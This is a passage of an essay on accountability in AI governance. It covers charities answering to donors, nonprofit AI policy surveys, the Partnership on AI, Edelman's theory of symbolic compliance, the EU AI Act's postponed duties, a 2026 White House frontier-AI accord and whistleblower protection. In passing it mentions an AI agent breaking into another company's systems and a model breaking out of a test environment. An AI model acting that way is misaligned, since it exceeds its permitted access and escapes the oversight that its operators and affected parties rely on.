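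The forums also have different powers. The foundation can refuse to renew its grant, the board can dismiss the director, and the police can end the partnership. A dissatisfied user can only close the window, and the charity may never learn why. A company's customers can take their money elsewhere, but people who get help from a charity usually don't pay for it. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees, who advised civil society organisations, said that "the customer of a non-profit project is the donor".

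Aid agencies have tried to correct this imbalance, with limited success. ODI's *Beyond accountability as feedback* describes a common criticism that schemes for accountability to affected people often turn into accountability to donors. For example, an agency might open a complaints line mainly to report the number of calls. Mayumi Fuchi, who interviewed 33 people, argues that accountability remains largely upward even though many agencies have adopted the Core Humanitarian Standard, which is meant to put affected people at the centre. A complaints line meets Bovens's definition of accountability only if someone has to answer the complaints and may face consequences. It is also unclear which schemes work. A systematic review by Noble, Moinul and colleagues (2025), *Downward accountability mechanism effectiveness*, found significant gaps in the research and named unequal power as one barrier.

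*Managing Upward and Downward Accountability Through Strategic Ambidexterity in an INGO Setting* (2025) studied one international organisation for two and a half years and found that its efforts to answer to donors and to communities could support each other.

*Choosing Your AI Path* (Wong, Brine and colleagues, 2026) describes a promising AI example. In 2024, leaders of the National Domestic Workers Alliance, an American organisation, took about a dozen elected members of its worker council to Silicon Valley to question AI companies, ethicists and lawmakers. The alliance later launched a chatbot that helps workers understand their rights and negotiate pay. It deletes their data after a week and passes workers to a human at certain points. A foundation paid for its development, so in this case a funder supported a design that protected users. The account comes from the alliance, its funder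 and a consultancy that advises nonprofits, so it may leave out disagreements.

### AI use and formal policy

Funders have the power to ask charities how they use AI, but few do. For *AI With Purpose*, Smith Arrillaga, Grundhoefer and Im (2025) surveyed leaders of 451 nonprofits and 215 foundations in the United States. Almost two-thirds of the nonprofits used AI, but 83% said that none of their foundation funders had talked to them about it. Of the foundations, 98% had no policy on whether the organisations they funded could use AI. One nonprofit leader avoided using AI in fundraising materials for fear of losing grants, but did not know whether funders checked for it.

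Half of the nonprofit leaders worried about bias in algorithms, but 65% said their organisations never discussed "equitable AI", which the survey defined as ethical development and use of AI that promotes fairness, inclusivity and justice. Some may have discussed bias without using that term, but the figures suggest that leaders' concern about bias doesn't necessarily lead their organisations to discuss it.

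Humanitarian workers use AI even more widely. The Humanitarian Leadership Academy's *How are humanitarians using artificial intelligence?* (2026) reports a January survey with 1,729 responses from more than 120 countries. Of the respondents, 95.3% had used AI tools for work and about 30% were using AI agents, but only 23.3% said their organisation had a formal AI policy. The share reporting a formal policy had been 21.8% in a survey of 2,539 people the year before, according to the Academy's *The humanitarian sector's AI paradox*.

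Local organisations had the most daily users, but only 13% of their respondents reported a policy, compared with 31% at international non-governmental organisations and 39% at UN agencies. Private companies fell between local and international organisations at 22%, so size and money probably matter more than commercial incentives. These figures are shares of people who chose to respond, not of organisations, and some respondents may not have known about a policy that existed.

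In the survey behind *Choosing Your AI Path*, which had 917 respondents, a higher share (38%) reported written guidance on responsible AI use, although guidance is a looser test than a formal policy. Respondents also volunteered to take part, and NTEN, the nonprofit technology network that helped run the survey, offered them a chance to win a free professional certificate or conference place. Even in this group, 57% said their organisation had not named anyone to oversee AI, and 69% had no funding for AI.

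The Harvard Humanitarian Initiative's *Humanitarian artificial intelligence begins before the model* calls AI "the technology of humanitarian austerity" because it promises efficiency to agencies that face more suffering with less money. The same lack of money makes it hard to pay someone to write and enforce rules.

Missing rules can have serious consequences in this work. One of Do-Ngoc and Carmel's interviewees had seen organisations email spreadsheets of survivors' data without adequate safeguards, and warned that typing questions about survivors into ChatGPT could also expose their data. A consultancy report by LSE (2026) examined possible uses of AI at ACCORD, which researches conditions in the countries that asylum seekers have fled. Officials use such research to decide asylum claims, so a wrong summary could contribute to someone being sent back to danger.

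### Critics of companies and governments

Civil society organisations also question companies and governments in public, but their need for money may affect what they choose to criticise. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Nonprofits are embracing AI but many struggle to find funding* covered a survey of nearly 200 nonprofits. Google's charitable arm supported the survey, though this doesn't show that Google influenced the results. But a group that hopes for another grant may avoid an awkward subject without being asked, and outsiders can't easily detect the omission.

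The Partnership on AI shows how money, access and membership can combine. Technology companies, civil society organisations and universities set it up to develop good practice together. Its initial funding came from Apple, Amazon, Meta, Google and DeepMind, IBM and Microsoft, according to its *Transparency and Governance*. It now has philanthropic funders too, and treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company can't pay for a particular project. This reduces companies' influence over individual projects, but a company could still stop giving.

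Access Now, a digital rights group, joined the Partnership on AI hoping to help "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as it wrote in *We just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It left about a year later, in October 2020. In its resignation letter, Access Now acknowledged that it had met and learned from other groups, but said it had not found that the Partnership changed member companies' attitudes or led them to consult civil society systematically.

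Access Now and the Partnership also disagreed about facial recognition. Access Now wanted a ban on its use for mass surveillance. VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI* reported that the Partnership had published educational material on the technology but taken no position on whether anyone should use it. Because the Partnership seeks agreement among its members, it will struggle to call for a ban on something that some of them sell.

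The best reason to take part is that a member may hear about a company's plans while they are still easy to change, whereas an outsider often learns of them at launch. Members can also influence shared standards. Partnership on AI's *Annual Report 2025* describes contributions to international standards and summits, and 13 new partners. Those are the Partnership's own claims, and contributing to a standard doesn't show that a company changed a product because of it.

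Membership takes up a small group's scarce staff time and can lend a company legitimacy. The company can point to respected human rights groups on the list of partners, much as Birch points to its reviewer in a sales brochure, even if it ignores their advice. Whether a group should leave depends partly on what it wants. A group that seeks a ban may waste years on compromise, while one that wants better documentation of models might find the same meetings useful. Access Now's one year of membership was also a short trial.

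Access Now still needed access after it left. Its *AI Action Summit* criticised Google from outside after the company dropped limits on using its AI for surveillance and weapons. But Access Now also signed Statewatch's *Joint letter to challenge the delay and limited transparency*, which asked the European Union to set up a promised advisory forum on its AI law. In July 2026, ECNL's *Open letter ITU AI Commission* asked a UN agency to let independent civil society participate in its new AI commission. A seat on a public body may be worth more than one in a voluntary partnership, because public bodies can make or enforce rules.

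A critic can be independent of AI companies and still not make clear whom it answers to. The Pro-Human AI Coalition, a group of more than 50 organisations launched in September 2026, presents itself as a counterweight to the industry's lobbyists. It also plans to design its own architecture for AI systems, so it may gain a stake in the market it criticises. Its criticisms could still be correct, but people who rely on them should be able to find out who funds the coalition and who chose its aims.

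A group that joins a company-funded body can protect some of its independence by setting terms beforehand. It could insist on the right to publish its disagreements, ask companies to answer recommendations in writing, and set a date for deciding whether to stay. Its main leverage is the threat to resign, which it can carry out only once. The threat is stronger if other respected members would leave too, since a company can easily do without one critic.

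## How law changes organisations and organisations shape the law

A legislature can, at least on paper, make a company change a product. Access Now had no such power over member companies of the Partnership on AI, though it could leave. Orlikowski's 1992 model includes government regulation among the institutional properties, along with competition, professional norms and a company's own procedures. Staff can use the law in much the same way as they use those procedures, even though the company doesn't write the law. When Birch's reviewer tells the product manager that an inspector will ask about older applicants, she is using the law as a resource in Giddens's sense. In Orlikowski's model, people's actions can also change institutional properties, including the law.

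### From a legal duty to a changed decision

Suppose a new law requires companies to test hiring software for age discrimination before each release. Several things have to happen before it can delay one of Birch's Friday launches.

A specific person has to be responsible for a legal duty. If the law addresses only "the company", the lawyers may forward the duty to the product team, who assume the lawyers are dealing with it. A named executive who has to sign a statement about a required test has a personal reason to ask how it went.

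A finance director can easily refuse a budget request for ethics work, but one that cites a legal duty is harder to refuse. Practitioners therefore often use regulation to win support.

The test also has to leave a record of what the team found and decided. Without one, an inspector who arrives two years later can't tell whether the release was careful.

Finally, the law has to carry a large enough sanction. Suppose that launching on Friday earns Birch €200,000 more than launching three weeks later, and that the regulator has a 5% chance of discovering the flaw. A company that cared only about its average profit would wait only if the fine were more than €4 million.

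New York City has had a similar law since 2023. Employers that use automated hiring tools must get an independent bias audit each year and publish a summary. For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found that only 18 had published audits. The other 373 may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that largely replace or outweigh human judgement, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs do. An outsider therefore can't tell an exempt employer from a negligent one. The audit must cover sex, race and ethnicity but not age, so an employer could obey the law fully and never learn that its software ranked women over fifty too low.

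### How vague law helped privacy officers

Kenneth Bamberger and Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley, found a case in which law did change companies from the inside. For *Privacy on the Books and on the Ground* (2011), they interviewed nine chief privacy officers whom their peers regarded as leaders. American privacy law looked weak at the time because there was no general privacy statute, and the main regulator, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), relied on a broad power to act against "unfair or deceptive" practices.

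The officers thought this vagueness had helped them. Companies couldn't give a junior employee a list of everything the FTC might later object to, so they needed a senior person who followed the regulator, talked to campaigners and predicted what customers would consider a betrayal. To do this well, that person had to see products while engineers were still designing them. State laws that required companies to tell people about data leaks gave the officers another argument to use with executives, who could read about their competitors' leaks in the newspaper.

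In *Privacy on the Ground* (2015), Bamberger and Mulligan compared the United States with four European countries. Privacy officers in Germany and the United States tended to be senior and to influence business decisions. In France and Spain, privacy work more often meant satisfying the regulator's formal requirements. But German law specifically required many companies to appoint a data protection officer, and it protected that officer's independence. So perhaps a law can be vague about what privacy requires as long as it specifies who is responsible for it, or as long as the regulator is active enough that companies fear the uncertainty.

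The main weakness of this evidence is that it comes from leading privacy officers, the people most likely to believe that privacy officers have influence. Waldman's later research found companies keeping privacy staff away from product decisions, which suggests that many others in the profession had less influence.

### How courts came to accept symbolic structures

The American sociologist Lauren Edelman also studied vague law and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't explain in detail how employers should comply. Employers responded by creating equal opportunity offices, written policies and grievance procedures. Edelman called these symbolic structures because they show attention to the law, whether or not they reduce discrimination.

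In Edelman's account, personnel managers and lawyers then told employers that such structures would protect them in court, at first with little support from actual rulings. As more employers adopted the structures, they came to seem like something any responsible employer would have. Managers also reinterpreted the law in their own terms. For example, they might handle a complaint of racial discrimination as a personality clash and move the employee to another team. Eventually judges, too, began to accept the structures as evidence of fair treatment. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, which means that a law gets part of its meaning from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

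*When Organizations Rule* (Edelman et al., 2011) tested the theory on a random sample of 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. The researchers looked for deference, meaning that a judge inferred fair treatment from the presence of a structure without examining whether it worked. Deference became more common over the period. Judges were most likely to defer when the employee had little power, and when they had to rule on something about the organisation that nobody could observe directly.

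The Supreme Court adopted a similar idea in two harassment cases in 1998. It ruled that an employer can sometimes avoid liability for a supervisor's harassment if the employer took reasonable care to prevent it, for instance by having a complaints procedure, and the employee unreasonably failed to complain. In principle a useless procedure shouldn't count, but the employee has to persuade a judge that it was useless.

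If courts treated AI ethics work like this, Birch could use its completed checklists as a legal defence, and the product manager's phrase "known limitation, to be revisited" would then protect the company rather than embarrass it.

### What would decide between them for AI

Both accounts predict that a vague AI law will lead companies to create offices and policies, so counting new responsible AI officers can't show which is right. A better test would send invented applications, identical except for age, through hiring software before and after a law takes effect, and do the same in places without the law. If the new officers have real influence, older applicants should do better after the law takes effect. Edelman's account would predict that the software hardly changes, but that regulators and courts give the company credit for having an officer.

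Research on employment suggests that the type of structure matters. *Best Practices or Best Guesses?* (Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly, 2006) combined federal workforce data on 708 American workplaces with a survey of their practices. Diversity training and evaluations did the least to increase the share of white women, Black women and Black men in management. Making someone responsible for the result, through a staff position or committee, did the most and also made other programmes more effective. Employers were not randomly assigned these measures, and those that appointed someone may already have been more committed. But the findings fit Bamberger and Mulligan's view that a person with the job can make a difference, and Edelman's view that many popular measures do little.

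The two accounts may also suit different AI harms. When an AI agent breaks into another company's systems, the victim can find out and complain, much as people learned of data leaks. A safety officer can then warn executives about a failure they have all heard of. Rejected job applicants seldom know why they failed, so a judge or regulator is more tempted to look at the employer's policies instead. This is easier to avoid with software than with human managers, because an inspector can run a thousand invented applicants through a program in an afternoon if the law gives the inspector access to it.

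### The structuration critique of risk-based regulation

Many AI laws are risk-based, meaning they impose stricter duties on more dangerous uses. The European Union's AI Act bans a few uses, sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" ones such as hiring, and leaves most others alone. *Regulating the Risks of AI* (Kaminski, 2023) describes a similar move by lawmakers in the United States.

In *Limitations of Risk-Based Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, Ballot Jones and colleagues (2025) use Giddens's theory to argue that this approach treats AI too much as a product whose risks a regulator can identify and contain, when AI and society keep changing each other. Suppose the supermarket that buys Birch's software at first uses the ranking only to sort applications. After a year, its managers interview only the top ten and have lost the habit of reading CVs, while applicants have learned to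 write for the software. The program has not changed since Birch assessed its risk, but a low ranking now does much more harm.

Their argument is theoretical. When they published it, the Act's high-risk duties did not yet apply to anyone, so they couldn't observe how companies responded. The argument can show what a regulator might overlook, but not how often regulators overlook it or whether another kind of law would do better. Kaminski's legal criticism overlaps with theirs and is more specific. She argued that risk regulation handles unquantifiable harms badly and often gives the public little say.

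The best reply is that a risk-based law can take changes in use into account. Ebers argues in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* that the risk-based approach is right, that parts of the AI Act depart from it, and that the Act contains the tools to correct this. For example, the European Commission can add uses to the high-risk list, and the Act describes risk management as continuing throughout a system's life. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025) propose in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks* that regulators consider structural and relational risks as well as functional ones. A regulator with thirty inspectors would also struggle to decide where to send them first without some ranking of risks.

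This reply shows that risk-based law need not treat risks as fixed. The practical difficulty remains, because the regulator usually depends on companies to report how use has changed. At the supermarket, nobody decided to stop reading CVs, so perhaps nobody thinks there is anything to report.

### The EU AI Act in December 2026

The AI Act would eventually give the supermarket a reason to notice. In June 2026 the European Parliament adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments. The resulting regulation postponed the main duties for standalone high-risk systems by 16 months, according to *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026). The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act takes full effect.

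| Duty | Who has it | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Assess and reduce systemic risks from the most capable general-purpose models, and report serious incidents | Model developers | Applies, and the EU's AI Office can enforce it |
| Tell people when they are dealing with an AI system | Developers and users of the systems | Applies |
| Run a risk management system, and set out the responsibilities of managers and staff | Developers of high-risk systems | Postponed to 2 December 2027, or August 2028 for AI in regulated products |
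| Assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority for it | Organisations that use high-risk systems | Postponed to the same dates |

The postponed duties are therefore the ones that would most change Birch and the supermarket. The duty on human oversight is unusually well targeted, because it covers authority as well as training. An overseer who couldn't disregard a ranking would not meet it, however much training she had. A company that buys a system also takes on the developer's obligations if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or repurposes it for a high-risk use, as Mills (2026) notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*. This would close some of the gaps between suppliers.

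But Edelman's process could easily occur here. For most hiring systems, developers will assess their own compliance, without an outside auditor. If they follow official European technical standards, the law will presume that they comply with the requirements those standards cover. Industry experts help write these standards, and companies can send more experts to the meetings than charities can. Much will depend on whether inspectors test the software or just ask to see the risk management file.

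The delay also matters because companies build up their AI ethics work when they expect a law. Deng and colleagues recommend that policymakers use this "signaling power of anticipated regulation". A reviewer who won a budget by citing the August 2026 deadline now has to defend it for another 16 months. The Act also generally exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the new deadline unless their design later changes significantly, so Birch has a reason to launch before then and change little afterwards. In the meantime, rejected applicants have to rely on Europe's existing ban on age discrimination in hiring.

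In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) also criticises the amendments, but for nearly the opposite reason. She thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the EU has given itself more time without fixing this. According to ALFIE's *EU AI Act implementation*, the amendments do simplify some obligations for smaller organisations. If the requirements really are too complicated, a small firm may spend its one reviewer's time on documents, using up the time for review that the law was meant to create.

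The rules for the most capable general-purpose models come closer to full accountability. Developers can sign a code of practice to help show that they comply. Signatories commit to dividing responsibility for systemic risk among an overseeing body such as a board committee, senior managers who own the risk, staff who monitor it, and others who provide assurance. They also commit to providing enough money, staff and computing power, and to promoting a "healthy risk culture". Since August 2026 the AI Office has been able to demand information, evaluate models itself and impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

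So there is an actor, a forum and a sanction. The authority of individual reviewers is less certain, because the code lets companies decide what their risk managers may stop. The code is also voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it in 2025, although it must still obey the Act. Culture is the hardest part to inspect. A company could meet the request about culture with a survey and a poster, so the AI Office would learn more by asking for examples of objections that changed a decision.

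### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The American accord of September 2026 includes many of the same offices but no regulator. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (as part of SpaceX) signed the two-page text. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) summarises it as four layers. First, companies that train and deploy frontier models should have internal controls for risks such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical threats. Second, an internal team should check that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems. Third, an independent outside auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. Fourth, an independent board committee should receive reports from the other layers and ensure that the company deals with the findings.

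The accord originally gave no dates. On 3 December the companies agreed to form the team and hire the auditor by 31 December 2026, according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. Stan adds that they are also to announce a roadmap for technical controls by then, and they committed to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027.

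This design is sensible in principle. The internal team and the auditor both report to a committee that doesn't run the products, so a product chief can't simply suppress a finding. But it is unclear from the summary whether the team can stop a training run or a release, or only report that a control has failed. A company could therefore meet the December deadline with a team of three people and no veto. Only the board committee can sanction anyone under the accord, and directors answer to shareholders, who may prefer a quick launch.

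The companies also decide much of what the auditors will examine. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, argues that the accord lets developers define the scope and scale of their own oversight. According to *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026), the auditors will assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended. This is a useful check for a model that breaks out of a test environment, but it would miss a system like Birch's planned salary feature, which is harmful because it works as intended.

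Avani Desai asks in *Schellman CEO* who will audit the auditors (Desai, 2026). She has an obvious commercial interest, since her firm sells accredited AI assurance, but the question is a good one. An auditor who wants next year's contract has a reason to go easy on the client. American law dealt with a similar problem in accounting after the Enron scandal. Since 2002, a listed company's independent audit committee has had to hire and oversee its auditor, and a separate public body inspects the auditors. The accord has no equivalent of that body. President Trump said he was considering a 10-person board to police AI safety, which might fill that role if it could inspect audits and publish its findings.

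Voluntary commitments can acquire legal force, which is the best answer to former FTC chair Lina Khan's claim that self-regulation by big technology companies is "a proven failure" (ABC News, *Former FTC Chair Khan dismisses 'constitution' signed by AI leaders to self-police*, 2026). The FTC built much of American privacy law by treating companies' broken privacy promises as deception. It might do the same if a developer advertised an independent audit that never took place, although it would have to show that the promise misled consumers.

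The accord says that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, but Edelman's theory suggests caution. The signatories have agreed to meet regularly to establish standards and best practices, and each will soon have its own minimum controls. If Congress later requires "reasonable" controls, a judge may look at what the leading companies already do. By then, those companies will have spent a year or more deciding what "reasonable" means. A law shaped this way could still be better than one written by people who have never run such controls, provided somebody outside the companies has checked which controls work.

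### Whistleblower protection

All these arrangements depend on information reaching the forum. If Birch's reviewer reports the low ranking of older women and her boss tells her to drop it, the board, the auditor and the regulator may never hear of it. Whistleblower law gives her another way to report it.

Under the EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019, companies with at least 50 workers must have an internal reporting channel and normally respond within three months. The reviewer can skip this channel and go straight to a public authority. If Birch then dismisses her, it has to prove that it did so for a reason other than her report. This matters a great deal because an employer can nearly always find something to criticise in a person's work. The Directive also protects public disclosure, for instance to a journalist, but in narrower circumstances, such as when the authorities have failed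 to act.

Since August 2026 the Directive has also covered reports of breaches of the AI Act, and the AI Office has an anonymous reporting tool. But workers can only report breaches of duties that already apply. An engineer at a company that develops powerful models can report that the company skipped its systemic risk assessment, but Birch's reviewer can't report a missing risk management system until December 2027. She might be able to rely on data protection law or wider national rules, but she would probably need a lawyer to find out.

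California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, protects staff at frontier developers who assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act, to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel. They must give the person who made the report monthly updates and brief officers and directors every quarter, so an executive who ignores a report would have to keep explaining why.

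The protection is narrow. A catastrophic risk means one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. Hiring software that unfairly rejected a million people would not qualify. The act also does not list outside evaluators such as METR among the recipients of protected reports, so staff who talk to them probably depend on their employer's policies for protection. OpenAI and the researchers it dismissed disagreed about its policies.

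Legal protection works better against dismissal than against less visible penalties. In the Movchan survey, AI workers who had kept silent most often feared blacklisting across the industry. A court can order an employer to compensate a worker it dismissed, but it can do little when other companies never invite that worker to an interview. A report to an authority helps only if the authority has staff who can understand it, the power to act, and honest answers from the people it investigates. Officials misled the Ombudsman's office when it investigated Robodebt, and the scheme continued for more than two years after the office reported.
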